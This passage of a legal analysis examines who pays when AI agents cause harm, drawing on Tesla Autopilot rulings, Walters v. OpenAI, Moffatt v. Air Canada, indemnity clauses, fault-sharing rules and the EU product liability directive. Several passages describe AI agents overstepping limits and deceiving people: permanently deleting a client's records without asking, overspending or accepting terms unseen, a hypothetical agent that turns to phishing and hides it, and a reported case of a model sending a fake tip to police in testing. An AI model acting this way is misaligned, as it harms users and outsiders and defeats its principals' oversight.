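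Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to end the case before trial. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), she allowed both claims to go to a jury.

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because everybody knows that a driver must watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about the answer. The name "Autopilot" was potentially confusing, and a significant number of consumers in Tesla's own surveys thought it meant that the car could drive itself. On this question, it did not matter whether McGee had seen Tesla's publicity, because the test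 was what an average consumer would find obvious.

Bloom's ruling on the messages in the car would be the most useful to someone harmed by an AI agent. She called the messages "more akin to instructions than warnings" because they told McGee what to do but not what could happen if he didn't. She held that instructions alone do not satisfy a manufacturer's duty to warn under Florida law. A notice such as "Review commands before running them" also leaves out the consequences. A provider could fix this by adding that a command may permanently erase files, though a Florida judge might still ask whether the notice was prominent enough.

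The manual described the dangers, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate. Bloom made an exception because a claimant can argue that the manufacturer caused the user not to read the warning. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, considered the manual hard to reach on the touchscreen. Tesla (2025) replied in a motion after the trial that the manual took one touch to open, and that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either. Tesla's reply is strong on the facts, but a provider that explains the risk of deletion only on a help page should expect a similar dispute.

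McGee had also testified that he was responsible for driving safely, even with Autopilot on. Bloom held that this did not make him the only person responsible, since an accident can have several causes and McGee had expected Autopilot, which he called his "copilot", to avoid a collision. A user who accepts a clause making her responsible for everything an AI agent does has conceded about as much as McGee did. Apart from any contractual effect, the clause should not prevent a jury from blaming the provider as well.

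### The verdict and the appeal

Cummings testified at the trial in Miami that drivers had been ignoring the car's warnings before the crash and that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads (*Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Tesla maintained that it expected customers to follow the warnings, the manual and the traffic laws (Fortune, 2025).

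On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla owed 33 percent of that, or $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are not reduced according to a defendant's share of the fault. Tesla's total of about $243 million was almost twice the plaintiffs' losses. McGee had settled with the family separately for an undisclosed sum.

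Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the verdict should warn Tesla that its "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. The strategy partly worked, since the jury gave McGee twice Tesla's share of the blame, but it did not remove Tesla's liability.

Tesla argued afterwards that McGee was the sole cause. His foot was on the accelerator, which kept the car going, and the car had given him one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even without Autopilot. But Tesla had warned drivers in its manual not to use automatic steering on roads like this one, and the car still allowed them to use it there. An agent's provider would be in a similar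 position if it warned customers in its guide to keep the agent away from live databases but the agent could delete one without any check.

The verdict does not prove that the jury found the warnings inadequate. The jury heard several theories of what was wrong with the car, and Tesla contends that nobody can tell which one it accepted. Tesla also complains that the plaintiffs inflamed the jury by accusing the company of hiding crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over data it had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

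Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, while the appeal was pending, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, for a total of roughly $170 million.

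In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict punishes the company for adding a safety feature, because nobody would have expected a car without Autopilot to monitor its driver or restrict where he drove. They fear that manufacturers will leave out such features, or add so many obvious warnings that customers ignore them all. AI companies could make the same argument about permission prompts if juries treated each safeguard as a reason to demand another. But the plaintiffs complained that Autopilot itself encouraged drivers to stop paying attention, and it can be reasonable to require a manufacturer to address a risk that its own feature creates.

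### Cases that Tesla won

In 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a curb on a city street while on Autopilot. Jurors told Reuters afterwards Tesla had clearly warned that the system did not drive the car by itself. Tesla also won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that crash had been drinking.

According to Marquette University Law School, *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victims were third parties. Hsu had accepted the warnings and was driving, so her jury could find that she alone was to blame. Benavides Leon and Angulo had received no warnings and done nothing wrong, but they would have got nothing from Tesla if their jury had blamed only McGee. An AI agent's provider would probably rather defend a claim by its own careless customer than one by that customer's client.

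Warnings also helped Tesla in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025). Jeremy Banner died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the highway. A Florida appeals court held that his family could not seek punitive damages, noting that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse" and followed industry practice. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and repeated warnings make a company look less reckless. Bloom nevertheless allowed punitive damages in *Benavides*, and the Eleventh Circuit will have to consider whether that decision was consistent with *Banner*.

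*Banner* could matter to AI companies even when nobody seeks punitive damages. In some states, a customer can defeat a liability cap by proving gross negligence, so a provider's notices might help it keep the cap even if they don't excuse a poor design.

Few of these disputes reach a jury. In mid-2026 Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). In September it settled another over a fatal Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck. Had that case gone to trial, the jury would have considered Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026).

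### When a disclaimer changes what a reader can believe

OpenAI's disclaimers worked much better in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in a Georgia trial court. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it, then produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the summary was false and never published it.

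Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost without a trial. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and the judge held that disclaimers bear on that question. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and Riehl, the user, had also seen signs in the conversation that the answer was unreliable. It didn't matter that Walters had never accepted OpenAI's terms as a party to this conversation, because the disclaimers affected what the answer meant to its reader and did not take away any of Walters's rights.

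The ruling has limited value for a provider whose agent deletes files, because a deletion can cause harm regardless of what anyone believes. The disclaimers would matter more if the user claimed that the agent was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, since that test also depends on what people reasonably believe.

Another part of the decision could help providers more. The judge rejected the idea that OpenAI was careless simply because it released a system that could make mistakes, and took into account its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. A provider's warnings show that it knew about a risk, but they can also count as evidence that it took care. Walters also failed to show any loss, which the judge treated as a separate reason to reject his claim, so the case would probably have ended the same way with weaker disclaimers.

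### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that a customer should have checked what its chatbot told him. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not give the reduction after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

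Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

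The decision is persuasive on the point that a company cannot excuse a wrong answer by pointing to correct information elsewhere. But it binds no other court, the sum was small, and the tribunal did not have to consider a disclaimer beside the chatbot. A notice such as "Check fares on our bereavement page before booking" might have changed the result by giving Moffatt a reason to doubt the answer.

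Another difference is that Riehl was using a general chatbot that had just told him it could not read the document, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own prices, which it could be expected to know. A business that uses an agent to serve its customers is therefore likely to get less protection from a general disclaimer than the company that built the underlying model.

### Suits over what agents do

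In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), legal experts see a particular gap in the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody might be liable.

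Weil's warning is about a different situation. The bookkeeper's claims for negligence or a defective product do not require her to prove that anyone intended the deletion.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops on Amazon through customers' own accounts. The main dispute is whether a customer's permission is enough for the agent to access Amazon's site. A ruling would help define what users can authorize, but it would not decide who bears the cost if the agent buys the wrong thing.

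### Why an agent's user is not quite like a driver

*Benavides* is a useful comparison because both companies told the user to supervise a system while advertising how much it could do alone. Several differences make the bookkeeper using the agent look less blameworthy than McGee. He was doing one continuous task and could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. He held a license, and traffic law required him to watch the road regardless of Tesla's advertising. The bookkeeper has no comparable training or legal duty. Her provider told her that the agent works unattended, and the dangerous command may have been one unreadable line among hundreds. She also may not have known that her agent could delete anything permanently, whereas McGee knew that the car would not stop at signs by itself.

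Other differences favor the provider. A driver has to react within seconds, but the bookkeeper had six months to copy her ledgers. A jury may also have less sympathy for her, because her $12,000 claim is for her own loss, whereas Benavides Leon could not have protected herself from McGee's car. *Benavides* concerned a death and serious injuries from a car, which is plainly a product. The bookkeeper would first have to overcome the objections to treating her agent as a product and her lost data as property damage.

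The provider's logs might matter more than either set of differences. Tesla knew that McGee kept ignoring its alerts and let him continue after a few seconds in park. An agent's provider can often see that a user approves every request within a second or two. If the provider then does nothing, the user can argue that it knew its instruction wasn't working. If it slowed her down, or required her to type the folder's name before a permanent deletion, she would look more like someone who had overridden a real safeguard. Providers may reasonably object that monitoring customers closely raises privacy concerns, but they can measure how quickly people press "Approve" without reading their files.

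### How fault shares would change the $12,000 claim

Suppose the bookkeeper sues the provider for negligence over her ledgers, the liability cap fails, and the jury finds that the provider was careless. Her recovery then depends on her share of the fault and on state law.

| State's rule | She is one-third at fault | She is two-thirds at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Damages fall in proportion to her fault, with no cutoff (such as California and New York) | $8,000 | $4,000 |
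| The same, but she recovers nothing if she is mostly to blame (most states) | $8,000 | $0 |
| Any fault on her part defeats the claim (such as Maryland and Virginia) | $0 | $0 |

A jury that treated her like McGee would give her about two-thirds of the blame. She would then recover about $4,000 of the $12,000 in California and nothing in most states. In most states she would recover $6,120 if she were 49 percent to blame, but nothing at 51 percent. The provider could therefore avoid paying anything in those states by proving that she was slightly more to blame than it was.

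That gives both sides good reason to argue about the backup as well as the review instruction. If the jury thought the instruction was unrealistic but assigned her one-third of the blame for keeping only one copy of her ledgers, she would recover $8,000 in every state that divides damages by fault. She might avoid the reduction by suing over a broken promise, such as one to keep deleted files recoverable, because courts usually do not apply comparative fault to contract claims.

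## Who pays when the injured person never agreed to the terms

The bookkeeper's client, which lost $30,000 when the agent deleted its records, never accepted the provider's terms. A contract binds only the people who make it, so the provider and the bookkeeper cannot agree between themselves that the client has no claim. California's Civil Code, which the California Assembly's *AB 316* summarizes, obliges everyone, "without contract", to abstain from injuring another's person or property, so the duty not to harm the client does not depend on the terms. The cap, the exclusion of damages and the arbitration clause therefore do not limit what the client can recover from the provider.

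The client might lose this advantage if the bookkeeper opened the account in the client's name with its permission, because the client could then be a party to the terms.

### What the client has to prove

The client's easiest claim is against the bookkeeper. The client hired her, so it can sue for breach of their agreement as well as for negligence, and a bookkeeper usually promises at least reasonable care. The client would point out that she let software delete its records and kept no copy. Her best protection would be a cap on her liability in that agreement. If the cap were the $6,000 the client paid her last year, the client would have to seek the other $24,000 from the provider, which could not normally rely on her cap.

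If she worked for an accounting firm, the firm would be the deployer. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but the law does not treat software as an employee. So the client would need to trace the loss to a person's decision, such as an IT manager's choice to let the agent delete files on a shared drive.

The claim against the provider is harder. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that the complexity and unpredictability of AI agents make both carelessness and causation hard to prove. Even a well-built agent makes some mistakes, so the client may be unable to show that more care by the provider would have prevented this one. A product liability claim raises much the same problem, because courts usually treat a harmful output as a question of design. The client would also have to show that its lost records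 count as damaged property.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When a doctor's carelessness may have changed the outcome, some courts award the patient's loss multiplied by the probability that it did. Suppose more careful testing would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing the deletion. The client would get nothing under the usual rule, which requires it to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused its loss. Under the malpractice rule, it would get 40 percent of $30,000, or $12,000. However, courts have mostly limited this rule to medical cases.

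The client also needs to choose its complaint carefully. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask likewise whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. A complaint about the missing recovery folder fits that inquiry well, but a complaint that nobody should sell unattended agents yet does not.

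### How the indemnity works

Suppose the client sues only the provider, because the provider has more money. The provider tells the bookkeeper about the claim and demands that she cover it. It then loses at trial, pays the client $30,000, and bills her for that sum plus $20,000 in lawyers' fees. If she refuses to pay the $50,000, the provider can pursue her in court or, under the terms she accepted, in arbitration. The client takes no part in this second dispute and keeps its money whatever the outcome.

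She might owe the $20,000 even if the client's claim had failed, because an indemnity that covers lawyers' fees usually also covers the cost of defeating a claim.

She has a good argument against paying the rest. The client can normally win against the provider only by proving that the provider was careless or its product was defective. In many states, courts read an indemnity as covering a company's own carelessness only if the wording makes that clear, and a clause about claims "related to your use of the service" may not be clear enough. She could also argue that the indemnity is unconscionable.

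If the indemnity is void, the bookkeeper may still owe the provider something. Many states let a defendant who has paid more than its share of a judgment recover the excess from others who were at fault. In California, a defendant who is partly to blame may have to pay a victim's entire financial loss, however small its own share of the fault. If the jury put 60 percent of the fault on the bookkeeper and 40 percent on the provider, the provider would pay the client the full $30,000 and could then recover $18,000 from the bookkeeper. The provider would normally have to pay its own lawyers.

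The table uses these invented figures. The client receives its full $30,000 in every row.

| Situation | Bookkeeper pays | Provider pays, including its lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid indemnity, and she can pay in full | $50,000 | $0 |
| Valid indemnity, but she has only $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Void indemnity, and she can pay her share | $18,000 | $32,000 |
| Void indemnity, but she has only $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

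If she has only $10,000, the provider collects no more under the indemnity than it would have collected for her share of the fault. The indemnity costs her most if she has a house or savings to lose. Insurance may not help much, because many professional policies exclude debts a person owes only because she agreed to them in a contract. Her insurer might pay the $18,000 for her own fault and leave her with the other $32,000.

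A provider may also hesitate to enforce an indemnity against a customer who pays $20 a month, because the publicity could cost it more than the customer can pay. It has more reason to enforce one against a large deployer.

The indemnity can even hurt the client. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so the client would collect $12,000 from the provider and the other $18,000 from the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper has only $10,000, the client would compete for it with the provider, which would be claiming its $12,000 and its lawyers' fees from her under the indemnity.

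The terms also make the rules on sharing fault one-sided. If the client sued the bookkeeper alone and she paid the full $30,000, those rules would normally let her ask the provider for its 40 percent share. The provider would answer that she had agreed to a $120 cap.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, would void any contract between businesses that shifts a leading AI developer's liability onto others. It would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm.

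None of this helps the client if both the bookkeeper and the provider lack the money to pay, as a new company selling agents might. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) discusses compulsory insurance for such cases, like the insurance drivers must carry.

### When an agent's deal binds its user

Some outsiders have a claim because the agent made a deal with them. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and an agent that orders 101 two-packs. The seller has done nothing wrong and wants to be paid for the order.

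Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under Massachusetts's version, *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include most AI agents. Under its official comments, such an agent is a tool and the person who uses it is responsible for the results, though the drafters foresaw that courts might have to reconsider this if software learned to act autonomously. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

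The dog owner has therefore probably bought 101 two-packs. Section 10 of the Act lets an individual cancel an order if they made an error while dealing with a seller's automated system and the system gave them no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. But here the dog owner's own agent made the error, and under the official comments, the ordinary law of mistake generally governs such errors. Her best argument would be that the seller had reason to know something was wrong, since few households need 202 boxes of dog food. That argument would be weaker if the seller's checkout page had asked for confirmation and her agent had given it.

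Courts may also draw on the law on human agents. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a deal binds a person if her conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that her agent had the authority to make it. Proskauer gives another example where a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. The shop receives a valid card and a delivery address but cannot see the limit she typed.

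A user whose human agent overspends could recover the excess from the agent. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and who may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Software has no money of its own, so the shoe buyer would have to seek compensation from the provider, whose terms probably cap or exclude her claim.

She might argue that the provider was her agent. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that software cannot legally be an agent, but a company that operates shopping software for a customer might be. The company would then owe her a duty to act in her best interests, one of the strictest duties in American law. A court would consider how she set up the software and what terms she accepted. Stern and Greenwood found that some providers already accept an agency relationship in their terms, and they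 suggest that other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors. Whichever label the terms use, a customer who keeps the shoes after learning the price may have *ratified* the purchase, or approved it afterward.

An agent can also accept a website's terms. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent signs up for a file-conversion site and presses "I agree". Section 14 suggests that she may have a contract with a site she has never heard of, perhaps with a second liability cap and indemnity. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law, and the tests in *Berman* and *Chabolla* depend on what a reasonable person would notice on the page, so they are hard to apply to software, which can read pale gray type as easily as black.

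Melcher, Culp and Harned warn developers in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that if an agent cannot bind its user to a website's terms, the website may block the agent or sue the developer for unauthorized access. They suggest that the agent should pause and show the terms to its user before accepting them, or at least keep a record for her to read later. Pausing is much better for the user. If she learns of the terms only afterward, she can close the account, but the site may already have her client's files.

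### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The ban took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to the bookkeeper who used the AI as well as to the provider.

The ban is narrow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, there were no examples of a defendant winning with this argument. The committee cited Air Canada's failed attempt in *Moffatt* and stressed that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case.

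Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature amended it in September 2025, and the final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". It also preserves every other affirmative defense (an argument that defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true).

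The provider can still make most of the arguments it would want to make. It cannot tell a jury that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. These arguments are similar, and judges will have to decide where to draw the line between them. The provider can also argue that the bookkeeper should have reviewed the command. And because the new law does not mention contracts, it does not stop the provider from enforcing her liability cap or demanding payment under the indemnity.

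### User, deployer or provider

The case for making users pay is that they choose the task, give the agent access and get the benefit. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues similarly from Promise Theory, a way of analyzing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a service is responsible for deciding whether to rely on it. In Burgess's account, the language model's output is only a recommendation, the agent decides whether to carry it out, and the user decided to use both. Burgess thinks users who accept the terms take on responsibility for safe use, except for serious bugs.

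That reasoning helps providers less than it first appears. Burgess also holds the agent responsible for resolving any problem involving outsiders, and its owner ultimately responsible for the agent. A provider that runs the agent in its own data center may be that owner. The principle is also hard to apply to the client, which received no service from the agent and had no chance to refuse one.

Herbosch makes a more persuasive case against users because he would hold them more responsible the better they can judge the risk. If a doctor uses a diagnostic tool fully aware of its error rate, it makes little sense to blame only the developer. By that standard, the bookkeeper is more to blame for keeping no backup than for not knowing that a command would bypass the recycle bin.

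A deployer often knows things that the provider does not. An accounting firm knows whose records are on its drive, can restrict the agent to copies, and can buy insurance for the loss. The clients it might harm can also ask about its precautions before they hire it. These are good reasons to hold a large firm responsible for the permissions it sets. They are weaker for a sole trader who accepts the default settings, particularly if the setup screen does not explain them.

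The argument for making the provider pay is that it can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Herbosch notes that developers choose the training, the design and the safeguards. Weil adds that the provider has less incentive to protect outsiders than users, because users who suffer losses can switch to a competitor. The bookkeeper's client has no subscription to cancel, so unless the provider has to pay for harm to such people, it will spend too little on protecting them.

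Weil therefore favors strict liability, which would give developers a reason to add safeguards as long as these cost less than the harm they prevent. Gilrein (2026), who represents TechNet, argued against a strict liability bill in Rhode Island that ignoring how careful a developer was "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". This objection is weak, because a careful developer would have fewer accidents to pay for. He also complained that the bill's broad definition of a developer would discourage people from releasing open-source AI. That objection is stronger, because someone who gives away a model has no customers to share the cost. Herbosch also worries that too much liability could delay imperfect tools whose later versions would benefit everyone.

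It seems fairest to let injured outsiders collect from any party at fault, and then divide the cost according to who could have prevented the loss. The provider could have added a recovery folder, and the bookkeeper could have copied the files. The ordinary rules on sharing fault already do roughly this in states such as California. An indemnity replaces that division with one the provider wrote.

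### When nobody may be liable

All of these arguments are easier to apply when somebody was careless. Weil describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent selects phishing and identity theft as the easiest way to do it, and hides what it is doing. The user did not intend this and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. The victims can sue the developer, but they would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. If they cannot, they may have no legal right to compensation from anyone.

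California's ban on blaming the AI would not solve this problem, because victims would still have to prove that somebody was at fault. The problem also arises in real cases. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. A person who knowingly sends a fake tip can face criminal charges, but knowledge is hard to prove when a model sent it.

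The gap may narrow as companies report more incidents of their agents deceiving outsiders. After such an incident, a developer cannot easily argue that the next one was unforeseeable. Victims would still need to show that a workable precaution existed.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to close the gap. It would make the developer liable to an outsider if the agent's conduct would have been a legal wrong for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. If a claim depends on a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind it would infer in a person who acted the same way. The developer could rebut that presumption. Under the House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), it could also escape liability by showing that the system met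 the standard of care for people doing the same job. Legislators introduced a new version in February 2026. In Congress, the draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

The Rhode Island bill might not help the bookkeeper's client. A human assistant who permanently deleted a client's records without asking would probably be negligent, so the agent's conduct might meet the bill's first condition. But the developer would be liable only if the user was not to blame, and the bookkeeper may be to blame because she kept no backup. If the bill did not apply, the client would have to prove an ordinary negligence or product liability claim against the provider, or collect what it could from the bookkeeper.

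## Limits on disclaimers in European and British law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) bars a company that sells a defective product from using its terms to limit its liability for the kinds of harm the directive covers, which now include the deletion of some files. If the bookkeeper lived in Munich, no contract could take away her claim for the photographs. The directive replaces a product liability directive from 1985, and each EU member state has to write it into national law by December 9, 2026.

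### Software and data under the new directive

Article 4 of the directive lists software as a product. Under the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the directive, this applies whether the software runs on a customer's device or reaches her "through a software-as-a-service model". An agent's provider therefore cannot argue, as it could in the United States, that the agent is not a product because customers subscribe to it and it runs in a remote data center.

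Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and so does a company that puts its own brand on somebody else's product. If a defective model makes an agent malfunction, the injured person can claim her full loss from the maker of either the agent or the model. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot's bad tax advice might fall outside the directive for the same reason, but an agent's deletion of data should be covered, because the recitals state that software can cause damage "through its execution".

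Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for three kinds of harm: death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property; and "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". Januschewsky (2026) explains to Austrian software developers in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the 1985 directive's 500-euro threshold for property damage disappears.

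The directive's exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for objects. A laptop used for both work and family life is covered, because the directive excludes only property "used exclusively for professional purposes", but a file with the same mixed use is not. According to the recitals, this is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The concern is understandable, since one bad update could damage millions of files at once, but the rule is hard on freelancers, who often keep work and private data together.

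The directive does not cover purely financial loss either, so it would not help someone whose agent booked the wrong flight or paid the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their agents cause. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over reviving such rules.

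### Warnings, fault and proof

A product is defective under Article 7 if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, and they consider, among other things, the product's design, its instructions, how the company presents it and its foreseeable uses.

Under Recital 31, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Recital 31 resembles comment l of the American Restatement, except that a European claimant does not formally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, though doing so would help her case.

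The provider can still rely on the word "otherwise" to argue that a clear notice is part of how it presents the agent, and that the public cannot expect an agent labeled experimental to be as safe as a finished one. That argument has some force, but advertising is also part of the presentation, so a provider that promises unattended work raises the level of safety that people can expect.

The same recital treats some misuse as foreseeable, including behavior that results from "a lack of concentration". Its example is a person operating machinery, but the description also fits a user who has approved fifty permission prompts and approves the next one without reading it.

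The bookkeeper's inattention may still reduce her damages. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation where the damage results from both the defect and "the fault of the injured person". The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. A missing backup is another plausible example, though national courts will have to decide how much it counts. But the provider cannot reduce its liability by blaming a third party. If the agent also erased a roommate's vacation videos from the bookkeeper's computer, the provider would owe the roommate the full loss, however careless the bookkeeper had been.

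Article 15 bans disclaimers by requiring member states to ensure that a company's liability to the injured person is not "limited or excluded by a contractual provision or by national law". Neither a $120 cap nor a clause making the user responsible for everything the agent does would affect a claim under the directive. But the ban probably does not cover every indemnity. If the provider paid the roommate in full and then billed the bookkeeper under its terms, the roommate would have lost nothing, so the bookkeeper would have to rely on other law to resist the bill.

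The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity, and under them she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The provider can try to rebut either presumption.

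A provider also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The recitals weaken any such defense based on an AI agent's unpredictability, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

### When an updated agent becomes a new product

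Article 2 of the European Union's new directive limits it to products that companies first supply or put into use in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, which left products launched that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software or data. So the old rules may still apply if an agent that went on sale in the EU in October 2026 deletes someone's photographs in 2028.

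That date is easier to apply to kettles than to software. Under EU product law, each physical kettle reaches the market separately, so one sold next year comes under the new rules even if the model is old. It is unclear whether each new subscription to a cloud agent also counts as a new product. A user who subscribes in January 2027 will argue that it does, and the provider will reply that it has offered the same product since October 2026.

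An update can also bring a product under the new rules. According to the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification was a software update or resulted from an AI system's continued learning. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

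A bug fix would not meet these conditions. A 2027 update that lets a chatbot delete files for the first time probably would, unless the provider had foreseen this change in 2026. Replacing the agent's model with a better one is harder to classify, because the new model may do the same work with fewer but more serious mistakes.

Providers therefore have a reason to describe future abilities in their first risk assessment, but a claimant who obtained the document could use it to show that the provider had anticipated the danger.

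Once the new rules apply, continual updating weakens the provider's defense. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defense when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. But releasing a safer version does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a provider can add a recovery folder without admitting fault.

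### Which countries are ready

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had prepared drafts and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany caught up in October, when its parliament passed a product liability act, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) told German app users that from December 9 they could claim for lost data. Januschewsky found on December 4 that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

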